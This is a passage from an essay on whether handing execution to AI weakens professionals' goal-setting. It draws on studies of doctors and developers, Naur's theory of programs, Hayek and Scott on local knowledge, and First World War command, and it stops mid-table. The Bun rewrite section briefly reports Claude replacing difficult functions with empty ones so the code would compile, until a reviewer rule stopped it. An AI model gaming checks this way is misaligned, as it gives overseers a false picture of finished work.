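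A survey by Lee and colleagues (2025), researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, gives some support to the link between reliance and complacency. Margondai and colleagues report that 319 knowledge workers described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. The more confidence they had in the AI, the less critical thinking they reported doing. The workers judged their own thinking and nobody tested whether their skills had declined, so the survey provides evidence about their effort while using AI but little about what they can do without it. They may also have been right to think less about tasks that AI handles reliably.

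### Workers who kept what they had gained

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that using AI can leave people more skilled. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), they studied more than 5,000 customer-service agents who answered questions by chat while an AI system suggested replies. When the system failed, agents who had used it still worked faster than they had before they got it. The gains were larger for those who had used it longer and had followed its suggestions more closely.

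The agents probably learned because the suggestions were examples of good replies, drawn from patterns in the work of the company's best agents, whereas a box around a polyp shows a doctor where to look but not why. The agents also still conducted every conversation and decided what to send. The inexperienced agents, who benefited most from the system, had a lot left to learn, while experienced doctors had less to gain and more skill to lose. Performance during the outages measured execution, as the Polish study did, so it doesn't show that the agents became better at deciding what customer service should achieve.

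Trials with learners have also had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews one in which about a thousand high-school students practised mathematics. Those with an ordinary AI tutor did 48% better in practice than students without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. Students whose tutor gave hints instead of solutions did not do detectably worse in the exam. In another trial, access to AI raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. The people who gained had mostly asked the AI to explain things. Those who had used it to write text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it.

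Fan's tentative explanation is that people learn when they do the thinking themselves. The best result came from a trial in which 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while AI evaluated their attempts. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations. When a supervisor only sets goals, the roles are reversed, and the AI does the work while the person evaluates it. If Fan is right, such a supervisor would learn little about execution but would still get practice at choosing goals.

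### Does worse execution mean worse goals?

No published study seems to have tested whether professionals become worse at choosing goals after working with AI. Sánchez (2026) reviews research on AI and doctors' reasoning in *Augmentation or erosion?*, and the Polish study is the only one he appraises that measured unaided performance after using AI. He searched for research on diagnosis, screening and detection, so he would have missed studies of how doctors choose the aim of treatment, such as whether to prolong a frail patient's life or keep the patient comfortable.

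The closest example in his review is a trial in which doctors worked through written cases, which involves interpreting a patient's situation as well as spotting something on a screen. Doctors with access to the AI model GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. The trial tested whether AI helped doctors while they had it, not what they could do after months of relying on it. The doctors also did not have to decide what medicine should try to achieve for a patient.

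A doctor who has become worse at spotting small adenomas may still judge just as well whether an 85-year-old should have a colonoscopy. That decision depends on the patient's health and wishes and on the risks of the procedure, and a doctor can keep learning about these while using AI to detect adenomas. The airline pilots Casner studied had kept most of their manual skill but made serious mistakes in navigation, so one ability can decline without the other. A fall in the detection rate cannot show whether other abilities have declined too.

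Poor execution could still lead to poor goals if it gives people false beliefs. Suppose the head of a Polish centre had seen adenoma detection fall from 28.4% to 22.4% and concluded that patients were becoming healthier. She might have cut back on colonoscopies when she should have asked whether her doctors were missing adenomas. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals record performance with and without AI separately, which would make this mistake less likely.

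Professionals' goals can also change while their skills stay the same. The Japanese doctors' detection rates did not fall, but if Henry and East are right, AI had led them to concentrate on small growths that mattered less. They would then have been pursuing a worse goal without choosing it, and a test of their unaided skill would not have revealed the problem.

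## What developers understand of code that AI agents write for them

Software developers usually have a say in what a program should do next, so their work includes some goal-setting. The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that writing the program prepares them for these decisions. He thought the main product of programming was the programmers' own understanding, which he called their theory of the program, and that the code and documentation were secondary. He took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom someone has a theory of an activity if they can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

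### From Naur's theory to cognitive debt

Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. A new team wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language. The original team gave them the annotated code, lengthy design notes and personal advice, and reviewed their plans for the extensions. In several major cases, the newcomers had overlooked existing facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and had proposed patches that would have ruined the compiler's structure. The original programmers saw this at once and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the compiler without their help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

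Naur thought that a programmer who has the theory knows at least three things that documents can't fully convey:

- how each part of the program relates to the part of the world it deals with;
- why each part is the way it is;
- how best to fit in a new demand, which depends on seeing what it resembles among the things the program already does.

The new team had already chosen its goal, the larger language, but lacked the knowledge to plan the work, a level below choosing the goal. It still got the compiler it wanted, because people who had that knowledge checked its plans. Naur relied on his own experience and that of people he knew, and gave no cases in which the documents had been enough.

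He also said that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. The program may still run and produce useful results, and nobody notices that it has died until someone asks for a change that no one can make intelligently.

With AI, a team can have a working program without ever understanding how it works or why it was designed that way. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a student team that built a product quickly but by week eight could not make simple changes without breaking something else. The students blamed messy code, which developers call technical debt. But when Storey, a software engineering professor, questioned them, none could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were meant to fit together. Storey calls this lack of understanding cognitive debt, and treats it as a property of the team because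 no single member needs to understand the whole system. The students also had what she calls intent debt, because they had not written down their goals, constraints and reasons.

Intent debt is most directly relevant to goal-setting. Storey argues that without a record of what a system is for, people can't form an accurate picture of it and AI agents may pursue the wrong objectives. She also suggests that cognitive debt can weaken people's understanding of the problem they are trying to solve. Developers normally learn about a problem by trying to build a solution and finding out where it doesn't fit. If AI builds the solution instead, their understanding of the problem may stop improving.

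Some developers told Storey that failing to understand AI-written code is just poor engineering, and that clear specifications and careful reviews would prevent it. In her newsletter article *Cognitive debt*, she agrees in principle but answers that AI has changed the incentives, because code is now so easy to produce that even a disciplined team can generate it faster than they can understand it.

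There are fewer independent anecdotes than there seem to be. Willison, who lost track of his own projects, was commenting on Storey's account, and Storey cites him as evidence that her case is not isolated. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis et al., 2026), a review of what practitioners have written, suggests that developers who no longer understand their systems may come to depend on AI for decisions they cannot evaluate. Their authority would then be nominal, but the account the review quotes in support appears to be Willison's again.

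### Experiments on engineers and students

Shen and Tamkin tested how much people learn when AI writes code for them, in a randomised trial that Anthropic published in 2026. They recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python every week but did not know Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that handle several tasks at once. Everyone built two features with Trio. One group had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request, and the other worked by hand. On a quiz taken without AI immediately afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67% (p = .01). The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The assisted group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

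The researchers watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the assisted engineers by how they had used the AI.

| Use of AI | Engineers | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% |
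| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |

People who used AI to understand Trio scored about as well on the quiz as people who had no AI. But the engineers chose how to use AI, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions, and the highest-scoring group had only two people. The quiz tested how well engineers had learned a new tool, so it is better evidence about never-skilling (failing to learn a skill in the first place) than about whether people understand the programs they are responsible for.

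In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave 54 computer science students 50 minutes to build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some students had an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that could not see their code and offered only general advice and snippets of up to five lines, so these students had to write most of the code themselves. All the students then answered 12 questions about their code, mostly from memory. Afterward, they had 20 minutes to add three features to the game, all using only the chatbot.

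The agent users built a more accurate first version in less time than the chatbot users, but understood it much less well, by more than 0.8 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered a large difference. They did slightly better than the chatbot users at adding features, but worse after the researchers adjusted for the accuracy of each student's first version. The researchers conclude that the agent users had better code to build on but were less able to build on it, and that these two effects roughly cancelled out.

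The evidence on comprehension is stronger than the evidence on adding features, which was adjusted for the quality of each participant's first version. A chatbot user whose first version was as good as an agent user's had much less help, and so may have been more able or more determined in ways not measured by a short test of background knowledge. If so, the adjustment would make the agent look worse than it was.

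The study also found that students who knew more about web programming built better first versions when they used a chatbot. Novices who used an agent did as well as the other agent users, although they still understood less of what they had submitted. A team leader who looked only at the finished games would have had little chance of telling who understood theirs.

The agent ran on GPT-4.1, which was far behind the best models by the time the study appeared, and the students could not use their usual tools. A better agent might write code that is easier to follow, but it might also need less correction, giving people fewer reasons to look at the code.

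Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, had 35 students, academics and professional developers each write one short piece of Java by hand and another with an AI chat. Each participant also read the description of a third task without doing it. The researchers then planted errors in both pieces and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participants, without advance warning, to find them.

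| | Self-written code | Code written with AI | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent programming | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | none |
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Time spent looking for errors | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Share of marked errors that were false alarms | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Participants found 11% more errors in code they had written themselves than in code they had generated, and took 20% less time. They clearly knew their generated code much better than a stranger's code they had not seen before, so writing prompts and checking the answers had taught them something. That comparison is slightly unfair, because the unseen code contained five errors instead of four. Participants who copied more of the AI's code and pasted more of the task description into their prompts were slower to find errors.

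Memory explained part of the difference. Participants said they found 59% of the errors in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the generated code. The debt was small in this experiment, since AI saved ten minutes of programming and added half a minute of searching, plus some missed errors. But each task was a single short function, and several participants expected the gap to grow with the size of the program. They also used a chat, so they had to fit the code into the program themselves. An agent does that for developers, which may leave them knowing less about the code.

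Oertel and colleagues also cite two smaller studies that found no clear difference in understanding. Qiao and colleagues gave 15 people an AI assistant for work on an existing program, and their performance improved but their understanding of the code did not change. Alakmeh and colleagues compared 21 people's comprehension with and without AI and found no major gap, although participants who let the AI lead did badly once they had to work without it. Studies this small could easily miss a moderate effect.

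All these experiments measured execution or monitoring. The researchers decided what to build and which features to add, so participants didn't have to judge whether a feature was worth having.

### Engineers at Anthropic

Engineers at AI companies have worked this way for longer than most. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and described a "paradox of supervision", in which using Claude well requires supervising it, which takes the coding skills that people may lose by using it. A security engineer recalled that Claude once proposed something "really smart in the dangerous way", as a talented junior might, and that only someone experienced would have recognised the problem. A senior engineer knew what a good answer looked like from years of coding without AI, but thought that someone early in their career would need deliberate effort to learn this. Bainbridge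 had the same worry about later generations of plant operators.

Junior staff were also taking fewer questions to senior colleagues, because they asked Claude first. Naur believed new programmers could acquire a program's theory only by working closely with people who already had it. If he was right, asking Claude first deprives juniors of another way to learn. But the senior engineer who regretted the change also thought juniors were getting better answers and learning faster.

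Some staff were unconcerned. One admitted to losing skills but no longer needed them and expected that they could come back. Another was learning faster in some areas because trying out ideas had become so quick.

Staff generally kept strategy and design decisions for themselves, as a goal-setter would hope to, but several said the boundary kept shifting. Between February and August 2025, the share of sessions with Claude's coding agent that involved design or planning rose from 1% to 10%. The survey was not anonymous, and people with strong views about Claude may have been more likely to answer. The arrangement has also changed since then. More than half of those surveyed said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work, but by the following spring Claude was writing most of the company's code.

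One developer's higher-level knowledge seems to have lasted longer than his practical skill. In *Stack Underflow*, Malouf (2026) describes taking a coding test after a long period of delegating to agents. He had been programming for over a decade and could still have taught the solution, but he could not write it. Casner's pilots, by contrast, could still fly by hand but had trouble working out what to do next. If Malouf is typical, developers may lose the parts of their skill that matter least for setting goals. But he was judging his own knowledge, and he also admits pasting colleagues' technical questions into an agent and passing on its answers.

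### When there is too much code to read

A developer who reads everything an agent writes can stay fairly well informed. In Balepur's study, the seven agent users who approved changes file by file got 78% of the comprehension questions right, compared with 62% for the six who accepted changes automatically. The first group also knew more to begin with, and still scored lower than the average chatbot user.

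*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a project that produced code faster than anyone could read it. Sumner created Bun, a widely used set of tools for running and testing JavaScript programs. In May 2026 he had Claude translate its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust, which rules out many kinds of memory error. He supervised the work alone, with about 64 copies of Claude running at once, and merged the result after 11 days. It added just over a million lines. To read them all in that time, he would have had to read about one line a second without sleeping.

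Sumner supervised the process instead. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, and had two other copies of Claude look for faults in each piece of code. He compared a lot of the old and new code himself, and checked that the reviewing copies were catching discrepancies. When he saw a recurring fault, he changed the instructions. At one point Claude was getting code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones, and he stopped it by adding a rule for the reviewers. Before merging, he ran Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks.

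In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) objects that the tests had missed many bugs in the old code and so could not show that a million unreviewed lines of new code worked correctly. Kelley created Zig and Sumner works for Anthropic, so each has a stake in the argument. Sumner reports that the translation introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed, and that the new version fixes 128 bugs in the old one.

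Sumner may have lost little of his understanding in the translation. He had written the first version of Bun himself, and Claude kept so close to the old code's structure that, in his view, anyone who understood the old code would understand the new code. His goal was also unusually easy to state, since the new program only had to do what the old one did. Developers who have agents build something new at this speed have no earlier version to compare it with and no earlier understanding to rely on.

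### How a missing fact leads to the wrong feature

One of the 19 faults illustrates how a gap in understanding might lead someone to choose the wrong goal. Bun stores long filenames in a list that grows in blocks. When Claude translated this part, it set the block size to 64 as a stand-in, where the old code had used 2,048 or more. This reduced the number of filenames Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and Bun crashed on some real projects that had more. A comment next to the block size marked it as a stand-in, and Sumner's team corrected it.

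Suppose someone had deleted the comment while tidying up, and a new product manager who had never worked on the code took over. Customers with large projects complain about crashes. She asks why, and learns that the program can hold 270,272 long filenames and that these customers have 400,000. Changing one number would solve the problem in an afternoon, but she assumes the limit is part of the design. So she makes the next big feature a way to split a large project between several copies of the program. The work takes three months, passes every test and makes all later changes harder.

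She did not know that nobody had chosen the limit, which was the fact she needed. She did not need to know how the blocks work or how to write Rust. Everything she had heard about the program's behaviour was true, but she did not know why it behaved that way, which is the second item on Naur's list. In Storey's terms this is intent debt, because the reason was no longer written down anywhere. An engineer who had worked on the old version would probably have remembered that it could handle millions of filenames. A manager who had only read its documentation could have known this too, if the documentation gave the figure.

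### Explanations on demand

The manager could also have asked an agent whether the limit could be raised, and it would very likely have said yes. Storey reports that some practitioners see little point in recording how a system came to be the way it is, because they think people can reconstruct whatever they need to know. At Anthropic, 42% of survey respondents already used Claude every day to understand code.

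Naur held that nobody could recover a program's theory from its documents alone. AI agents seriously challenge his view because, unlike documents, they can answer questions. An agent that can explain a program, justify its design and say how best to change it does most of what he thought only a person with the theory could do. He believed only people could do this because it depends on seeing similarities that no set of rules can capture. AI models learn from examples and do not rely on a written set of rules, so his argument does not clearly apply to them.

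Agents can also maintain code they wrote earlier if it still passes all the earlier tests. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents series of three changes to make to real programs. For the later changes, the agents started either from their own earlier work or from the human developers' version. When their own code still passed the earlier tests, they did just as well with it as with the developers' code. But two-thirds of the time it did not pass, and then they almost never ended up with a program that passed everything. The agents also did not choose the changes, so the study supports handing over maintenance more than handing over the choice of what to build.

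It is less clear how much people learn from the explanations. The engineers in Shen and Tamkin's study who asked for them did well. But in Balepur's study, the six students who asked the agent to explain the code scored 64% on comprehension, about the same as those who copied the task description into their prompts (65%). Perhaps students asked because they were already lost. According to *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), no one has traced which practices prevent cognitive debt outside the classroom, so it is not known whether explanations, or quizzes on the code, would help working developers.

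People may also ask an agent for a result without asking for an explanation. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes developers who could not understand a faulty program, so they had an agent repair it and then ran the tests. The program worked again, but the developers understood it no better and depended more on the agent.

An agent can't look up a reason that nobody recorded, though it may be able to suggest a plausible one. A goal-setter also has to realise that there is something to ask. The product manager asked why the program crashed and got a correct answer, but she needed to know whether the limit had to exist. Willison could have asked his agents at any time what his programs did and how they worked, but he does not say whether he tried.

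## Hayek on knowledge that cannot be sent to the centre

Naur thought that documents could not fully convey what programmers know about their program. Forty years earlier, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) had made a related point about economies in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He argued that nobody could run an economy well from the centre, because much of the relevant knowledge is scattered among people who have no good way of sending it there.

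### The dispute over socialist planning

In 1920 Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state could not plan rationally. If the state owns every factory and machine, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. Planners then can't tell whether a tonne of steel would do more good in a railway or in tractors. Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that a central planning board could set the prices itself. Managers of state enterprises would respond to these prices, and the board would raise them for goods that ran short and lower them for goods in surplus. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) points out that Lange's procedure was already a kind of algorithm.

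Hayek thought the people in such debates misunderstood the problem. If planners knew everyone's preferences, all the available resources and every method of production, they could find the best plan by logic alone, moving each resource between uses until no further move brought a gain. But nobody has all that knowledge, and Hayek wrote that starting from the assumption that someone does is "to assume the problem away".

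### Knowledge of time and place

Hayek allowed that a panel of well-chosen experts might be the best people to hold knowledge of general scientific rules. He was more interested in situated knowledge, which concerns the particular circumstances of a time and place, such as knowing that a machine is standing idle or that a warehouse has spare stock that could cover an interruption in supplies. A shipper uses this kind of knowledge to make a living by finding cargo for steamers that would otherwise sail half empty.

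This knowledge soon goes out of date. Hayek held that economic problems arise only because things change. If nothing changed, planners could draw up one plan and keep to it. In practice, managers struggle constantly just to stop costs from rising, and goods keep flowing because one supplier steps in when another fails to deliver. By the time a central board heard about an idle machine and sent an order, the machine might already be in use.

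Statistics don't solve the problem, because anyone who compiles them has to ignore differences between the things counted. A national figure for timber stocks combines planks of different quality in different places, but a builder may need a particular kind of plank nearby. Totals also change less than the details do, so people who look only at totals may underestimate how much is changing. Mintzberg later made a similar complaint about the data that reach senior managers.

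Hayek concluded that decisions that depend on such facts should be left to the "man on the spot". His argument does not rely on tacit knowledge, although later writers often combine the two. The shipper could easily say which steamer has room, but there are far too many facts like this to report, they change too fast, and the shipper doesn't know which of them a distant planner would need.

### The price of tin

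People on the spot know their own circumstances but little about the rest of the economy. Hayek argued that prices supply most of the information they lack. In his example, a source of tin disappears or someone finds a profitable new use for tin. Either way, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Users need to know only that they should economise on it.

A maker of food cans might realise it could coat some cans more thinly. A maker of solder, whose customers will accept no substitute, might keep buying tin at the higher price. Some food companies might switch to glass jars, which would raise the demand for glass and affect everyone who uses it. The tin would go to the people who found it hardest to do without, although hardly any of them would know why it had become scarce. Hayek compared these buyers to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials.

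Hayek thought it very significant that the cause of the tin shortage did not matter. The cause does not matter for small adjustments, but it matters more for long-term plans. A can maker deciding whether to build a factory for aluminium cans would want to know whether a mine was flooded for a month or had run out for good. The can maker could not learn this from today's price, though a market in tin for future delivery would help. Hayek also conceded that the adjustments are never perfect and that prices work less well when they are slow to change. He did not test how well people respond to prices.

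Lange could have answered that his board's prices would serve the same purpose. Hayek's essay barely discusses Lange's scheme, but it implies that the board would have to wait for a shortage to appear in its figures, and would probably set one price for goods that differed in quality or location. In a market, a trader who hears about a flooded tin mine can buy tin that afternoon, which pushes up the price before anyone runs out.

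### Practical knowledge and the groundnut scheme

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott studied what happens when planners ignore local knowledge. He borrowed the Greek word *mētis* for practical skill that people acquire through experience and adapt to changing conditions. When a large ship approaches a major port, for instance, its captain usually hands over to a local pilot, who knows that port's currents, sandbars and traffic. Much of this knowledge would be useless in another port.

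Scott argued that formal plans depend on such skills without mentioning them. During a dispute at the heavy-equipment maker Caterpillar, workers went back to the procedures its engineers had specified and dropped the faster methods they had devised themselves, knowing that this would slow the work and lower its quality. The official procedures were an example of what Hollnagel and Dekker call work-as-imagined.

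One of Scott's cases is a scheme to grow groundnuts (peanuts) in Tanganyika, now mainland Tanzania, after the Second World War. The colonial government and a subsidiary of Unilever planned to clear 3 million acres of bush and grow more than half a million tons of nuts for cooking oil. The planners used general figures for how long tractors take to clear land and how much fertiliser a crop needs. They surveyed the area for nine weeks, much of that time from the air, and ran no trials. The clay soil turned out to compact in the dry season, the rain was irregular and the machinery did not suit the ground. By 1950, when the planners abandoned the scheme, workers had cleared less than a tenth of the land and grown fewer nuts than they had sown.

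This was a failure of goal-setting as well as execution, because the target was never feasible. But it is weak evidence that the centre *cannot* obtain local knowledge. Soil surveys and a few trial plots, which the planners did not wait for, would have revealed most of the problems.

Another of Scott's cases is closer to Hayek's argument. In the lower Shire Valley, in what is now Malawi, colonial officials told farmers to build ridges to prevent erosion. The farmers resisted, and later research found they were right. On sandy soil, ridges led to bigger gullies in the rainy season and dried out the ground in the dry season, which encouraged white ants to attack the roots. The officials had a sound general rule but didn't know it failed there. But Scott chose his cases because they went badly, so they can't show how often distant planners fail.

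### What the argument implies for goal-setters

Hayek wrote about knowledge that a central authority never had, so his argument doesn't support the claim that people lose understanding when they stop doing the work. If the hospital director had once been a surgeon, most of what she knew about the state of the wards would have gone out of date within weeks after she left. Operating one day a week would keep her informed about one theatre, but she would still need others to tell her about the rest.

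The argument also supports delegating execution. If the director took decisions away from her surgeons, she would be taking them from the people who know which patient got worse overnight and which nurse is off sick.

The tin example also helps the opposing view, since it describes thousands of people acting sensibly on very little information. But while the price saves the can maker from having to learn about other people's businesses, he still combines it with detailed knowledge of his own. A goal-setter who receives only a summary of the work she directs has something like the price, but lacks the detailed knowledge to combine with it.

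A supervisor can sometimes do without local knowledge. The owner of a chain of shops can simply tell each manager to make a profit. Rents, wages and the cost of stock reflect, at least roughly, what those resources are worth in other uses, so a manager who wastes them will make less money. The hospital director has no such figure. Waiting times show how long patients queue, but not what the surgeons gave up to shorten the queue, such as cancelled follow-up appointments, which had no market price. Whether cutting waits by a third is sensible also depends on facts about her hospital. Hayek's argument counts against goal-setters when they have no signal that works like a price and the right goal depends on local facts. It has little force against a minister who wants to ban smoking in every hospital, because the case for a ban hardly depends on local facts.

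Even when there is a price, it may be misleading. From the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, often Norway spruce. Scott reports that the first crop was so profitable that hardly anyone tried to go back to mixed woodland. The damage became clear only after about a century, by which time poorer soil had helped reduce the output of pure spruce forests by 20 to 30%. The price of timber had encouraged the foresters because it did not reflect the damage to the soil. Scott accordingly refused to treat his book as a case for free markets, which he thought could simplify the world as ruthlessly as states do. The economist Brad DeLong (1999) still found it odd that Scott had not given more credit to Mises and Hayek, whose conclusions he had largely reached again.

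The centre can also learn more by simplifying what it manages, as the foresters did. They could manage identical trees in straight rows from tables and maps, which they could never have done with the old woodland. Levy (2010), in *Letters to the Editor*, notes that while Hayek's planners remain ignorant, Scott's change society to make it easier to know, and often learn much of what they need for their own purposes. A hospital director who made every ward follow the same procedures would understand the wards better, but might remove the local adjustments that made some of them work.

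### AI and central planning

Lange later thought of the market as an outdated computer. The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* quotes him as suggesting that an electronic computer could solve the necessary equations "in less than half a second". Faster calculation alone does not answer Hayek, because the computer still needs the facts. AI might be able to collect those facts too, and Acemoglu (2023) suggested that it could change the terms of Hayek's argument.

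Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, developed this idea in a model of a company with a headquarters and two local managers, each running a café, for example. All three choose how much effort to invest before they divide the proceeds, and each one's share depends partly on what they could produce without the others. The model compares headquarters owning both cafés with each manager owning one.

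The answer depends on two numbers. The first, λ, is how many times more productive a manager's effort becomes when headquarters runs the cafés together. The second, α, is the fraction of her usual productivity that a manager would keep if she ran her café without headquarters. Central ownership is certain to produce more if

λ > 1 + 3α.

If a manager could keep a fifth of her productivity on her own (α = 0.2), central ownership is certain to win once coordination makes her effort more than 1.6 times as productive. It may also win below that threshold.

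Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model Hayek's view by assuming that managers cannot pass their local knowledge to headquarters and that a café is worthless without it. Ownership then gives managers more reason to invest but gives headquarters no extra reason, so the managers should own the cafés. If AI can transfer the knowledge to headquarters, this reason for manager ownership disappears and the first condition applies again.

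Headquarters must also be able to process what it receives. With N cafés, of which it can keep track of only K, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten cafés and the same α, the threshold is about 2.5 if headquarters can keep track of five cafés and about 1.2 if it can track all ten. AI that processes more information therefore also favours the centre.

There is some evidence for both effects. The customer-service system in Brynjolfsson's earlier study could pass on skills that the best agents might not have been able to describe. Even in the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies had a computer system at headquarters that decided when each shop should mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said a shop manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that the four largest US retailers' combined market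 share rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. But companies can grow for many reasons, and none of this evidence measures whether headquarters chose better goals than local managers would have.

In the published comment *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb argues that AI could just as well have the opposite effect. In a franchise, much of the tacit knowledge is at headquarters, in areas such as marketing and supply chains, while a manual already covers many local decisions. A restaurant owner with AI could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of one company supports conclusions about socialism.

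Economists of the Austrian school, who follow Mises and Hayek, object that much important knowledge does not exist until people compete. Boettke and Candela (2023), in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, argue that better computation cannot replace this process of discovery. The Cosmos Institute makes the same point with the Sony Walkman. Sony's market research found no demand for a portable tape player that could not record, and most of the company opposed making one. Its co-founder Akio Morita had noticed people carrying large stereos to the beach, and he launched the Walkman anyway in 1979. Until it went on sale, no fact existed about how many people wanted one, so a planner could not have collected it.

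The Walkman example is a good objection to planning from existing data, but a central authority could also try things out, with or without AI. It also shows successful goal-setting from the top, since Morita overruled people who were closer to execution than he was. He had learned something important by watching customers, and he didn't need to assemble tape players to learn it.

Polanyi held that no amount of theory could replace a driver's tacit knowledge, but the Cosmos Institute, which takes the Austrian side, concedes that cars can now drive themselves. It replies that driving is a narrow physical task, whereas a bank manager who senses that a borrower is in trouble draws on years of dealing with people in her community. An AI system might still learn to make the same judgements from enough examples, but in practice somebody has to decide what to record. If the bank keeps a transcript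 of the meeting but not the borrower's hesitation, a system trained on its files cannot learn from the hesitation.

The AI developer Thinking Machines cited Hayek to argue that a centralised AI would face "the same challenge" as central planners, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by DBx (2026) on the blog Cafe Hayek. Simulations have not settled the matter. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* compares several ways of allocating resources, but acknowledges that its experiment does not yet include a common problem of discovery, the part Hayek's followers consider most important.

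If Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are right, centralisation could also reduce the supply of local knowledge. A manager who owns her café has a good reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because she would still profit from knowing it if she left the chain. Once headquarters owns the café and can copy what she knows, she has less to gain from learning it. Headquarters might then have to use AI to discover local tastes without her help. Their model also treats headquarters as a single party, so it doesn't distinguish a director who understands the cafés from one who only owns software containing that knowledge.

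## First World War generals and conditions at the front

British generals of the First World War are probably the most famous example of leaders accused of setting goals without knowing local conditions. Their critics say they planned battles in châteaux far behind the line and ordered attacks over ground that nobody could cross. Bourne, in *Lions led by donkeys*, describes their reputation for sending men to die on battlefields "the state of which they were culpably ignorant". Deciding where to attack and when to stop is goal-setting, so this case tests the argument more directly than the studies of pilots and doctors.

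### The Kiggell story

In 1917 the British fought for more than three months to reach the Belgian village of Passchendaele, while rain and shellfire turned the ground into a swamp. Lieutenant-General Sir Launcelot Kiggell was chief of staff to the British commander-in-chief, Sir Douglas Haig. The story goes that he first visited the battlefield on 7 November, the day after the village fell. As his car approached the mud he burst into tears and said, "Good God, did we really send men to fight in that?" Someone with him replied that it was worse further up.

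*The General Who Wept* (Moore, 2017) traces how the story grew. David Lloyd George, who had been prime minister during the battle, published it in his memoirs nearly 20 years later without naming the officer. Frank Owen, a biographer of Lloyd George, named Kiggell in 1954, and Leon Wolff added the date in 1958. In a version by Winston Churchill's doctor, Lord Moran, the officer asks about a stream and learns that his map shows it as a road. The novelist Dennis Wheatley attributed the tears to a different general.

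Historians have good reason to doubt the story. Lloyd George was defending his own record, and Kiggell died the year Owen named him, leaving no account of his own. Moore concludes that nobody can say whether it happened, though Forces News' *Third Ypres* still repeats it, qualified only by "apparently".

Even if the story is true, it shows only that Kiggell had not seen the mud, and he may have read about it every day. He was also unusual in having reached high rank without commanding troops in the field. Other generals had plenty of field experience from Sudan or South Africa, but much of what they had learned there no longer applied.

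### Why commanders stayed behind the line

A general had a practical reason to stay at headquarters, because the telephone lines met there. If he walked up to a trench, he could see a few hundred metres of the battle, but the rest of his force could not easily reach him.

British communication lines worked best behind the trenches. According to Hall (2017), in *Organisation*, the army's Signal Service carried messages only as far forward as the headquarters of each battalion, a unit of up to about a thousand men, and the infantry used their own signallers beyond that. A committee had proposed a more unified service before the war, but the General Staff objected. Hall considers this division of responsibility a serious weakness in the first half of the war. The director of signals in France also began with one staff officer and three clerks, which made it almost impossible for him to coordinate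 the units under him.

Once an attack began, soldiers had to carry telephone wire across open ground, where shells soon cut it. They could also use pigeons, visual signals and runners, but runners had to cross the same ground. Commanders therefore lost contact with their troops when they most needed to know what was happening.

Wireless might have solved the problem, and Mike Bullock and Laurence Lyons have argued that prejudice among senior officers delayed its adoption. Hall replies that no army had a set one man could carry until well into the war, and that British factories struggled to make the valves for better sets. He quotes an engineer, Major Tom Vincent Smith, who thought commanders were too enthusiastic. According to Smith, they imagined that a telephone without wires would remove every difficulty, and asked the engineers for "all sorts of impossible things". These commanders did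 not understand what was feasible, but the engineers did and could tell them.

### Thiepval on 1 July 1916

On the first day of the Battle of the Somme, the 36th (Ulster) Division attacked uphill near Thiepval in northern France. It was part of X Corps, a group of divisions under one commander. Major-General Oliver Nugent, who commanded the 36th, planned to take the first four lines of German trenches with two brigades and then send a third, the 107th, through them to take the fifth. The divisions on either side were supposed to advance too.

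| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:30 a.m. | The infantry attack begins. |
| 8:00 | Nugent's headquarters hears that the Germans have retaken their front line to the north. |
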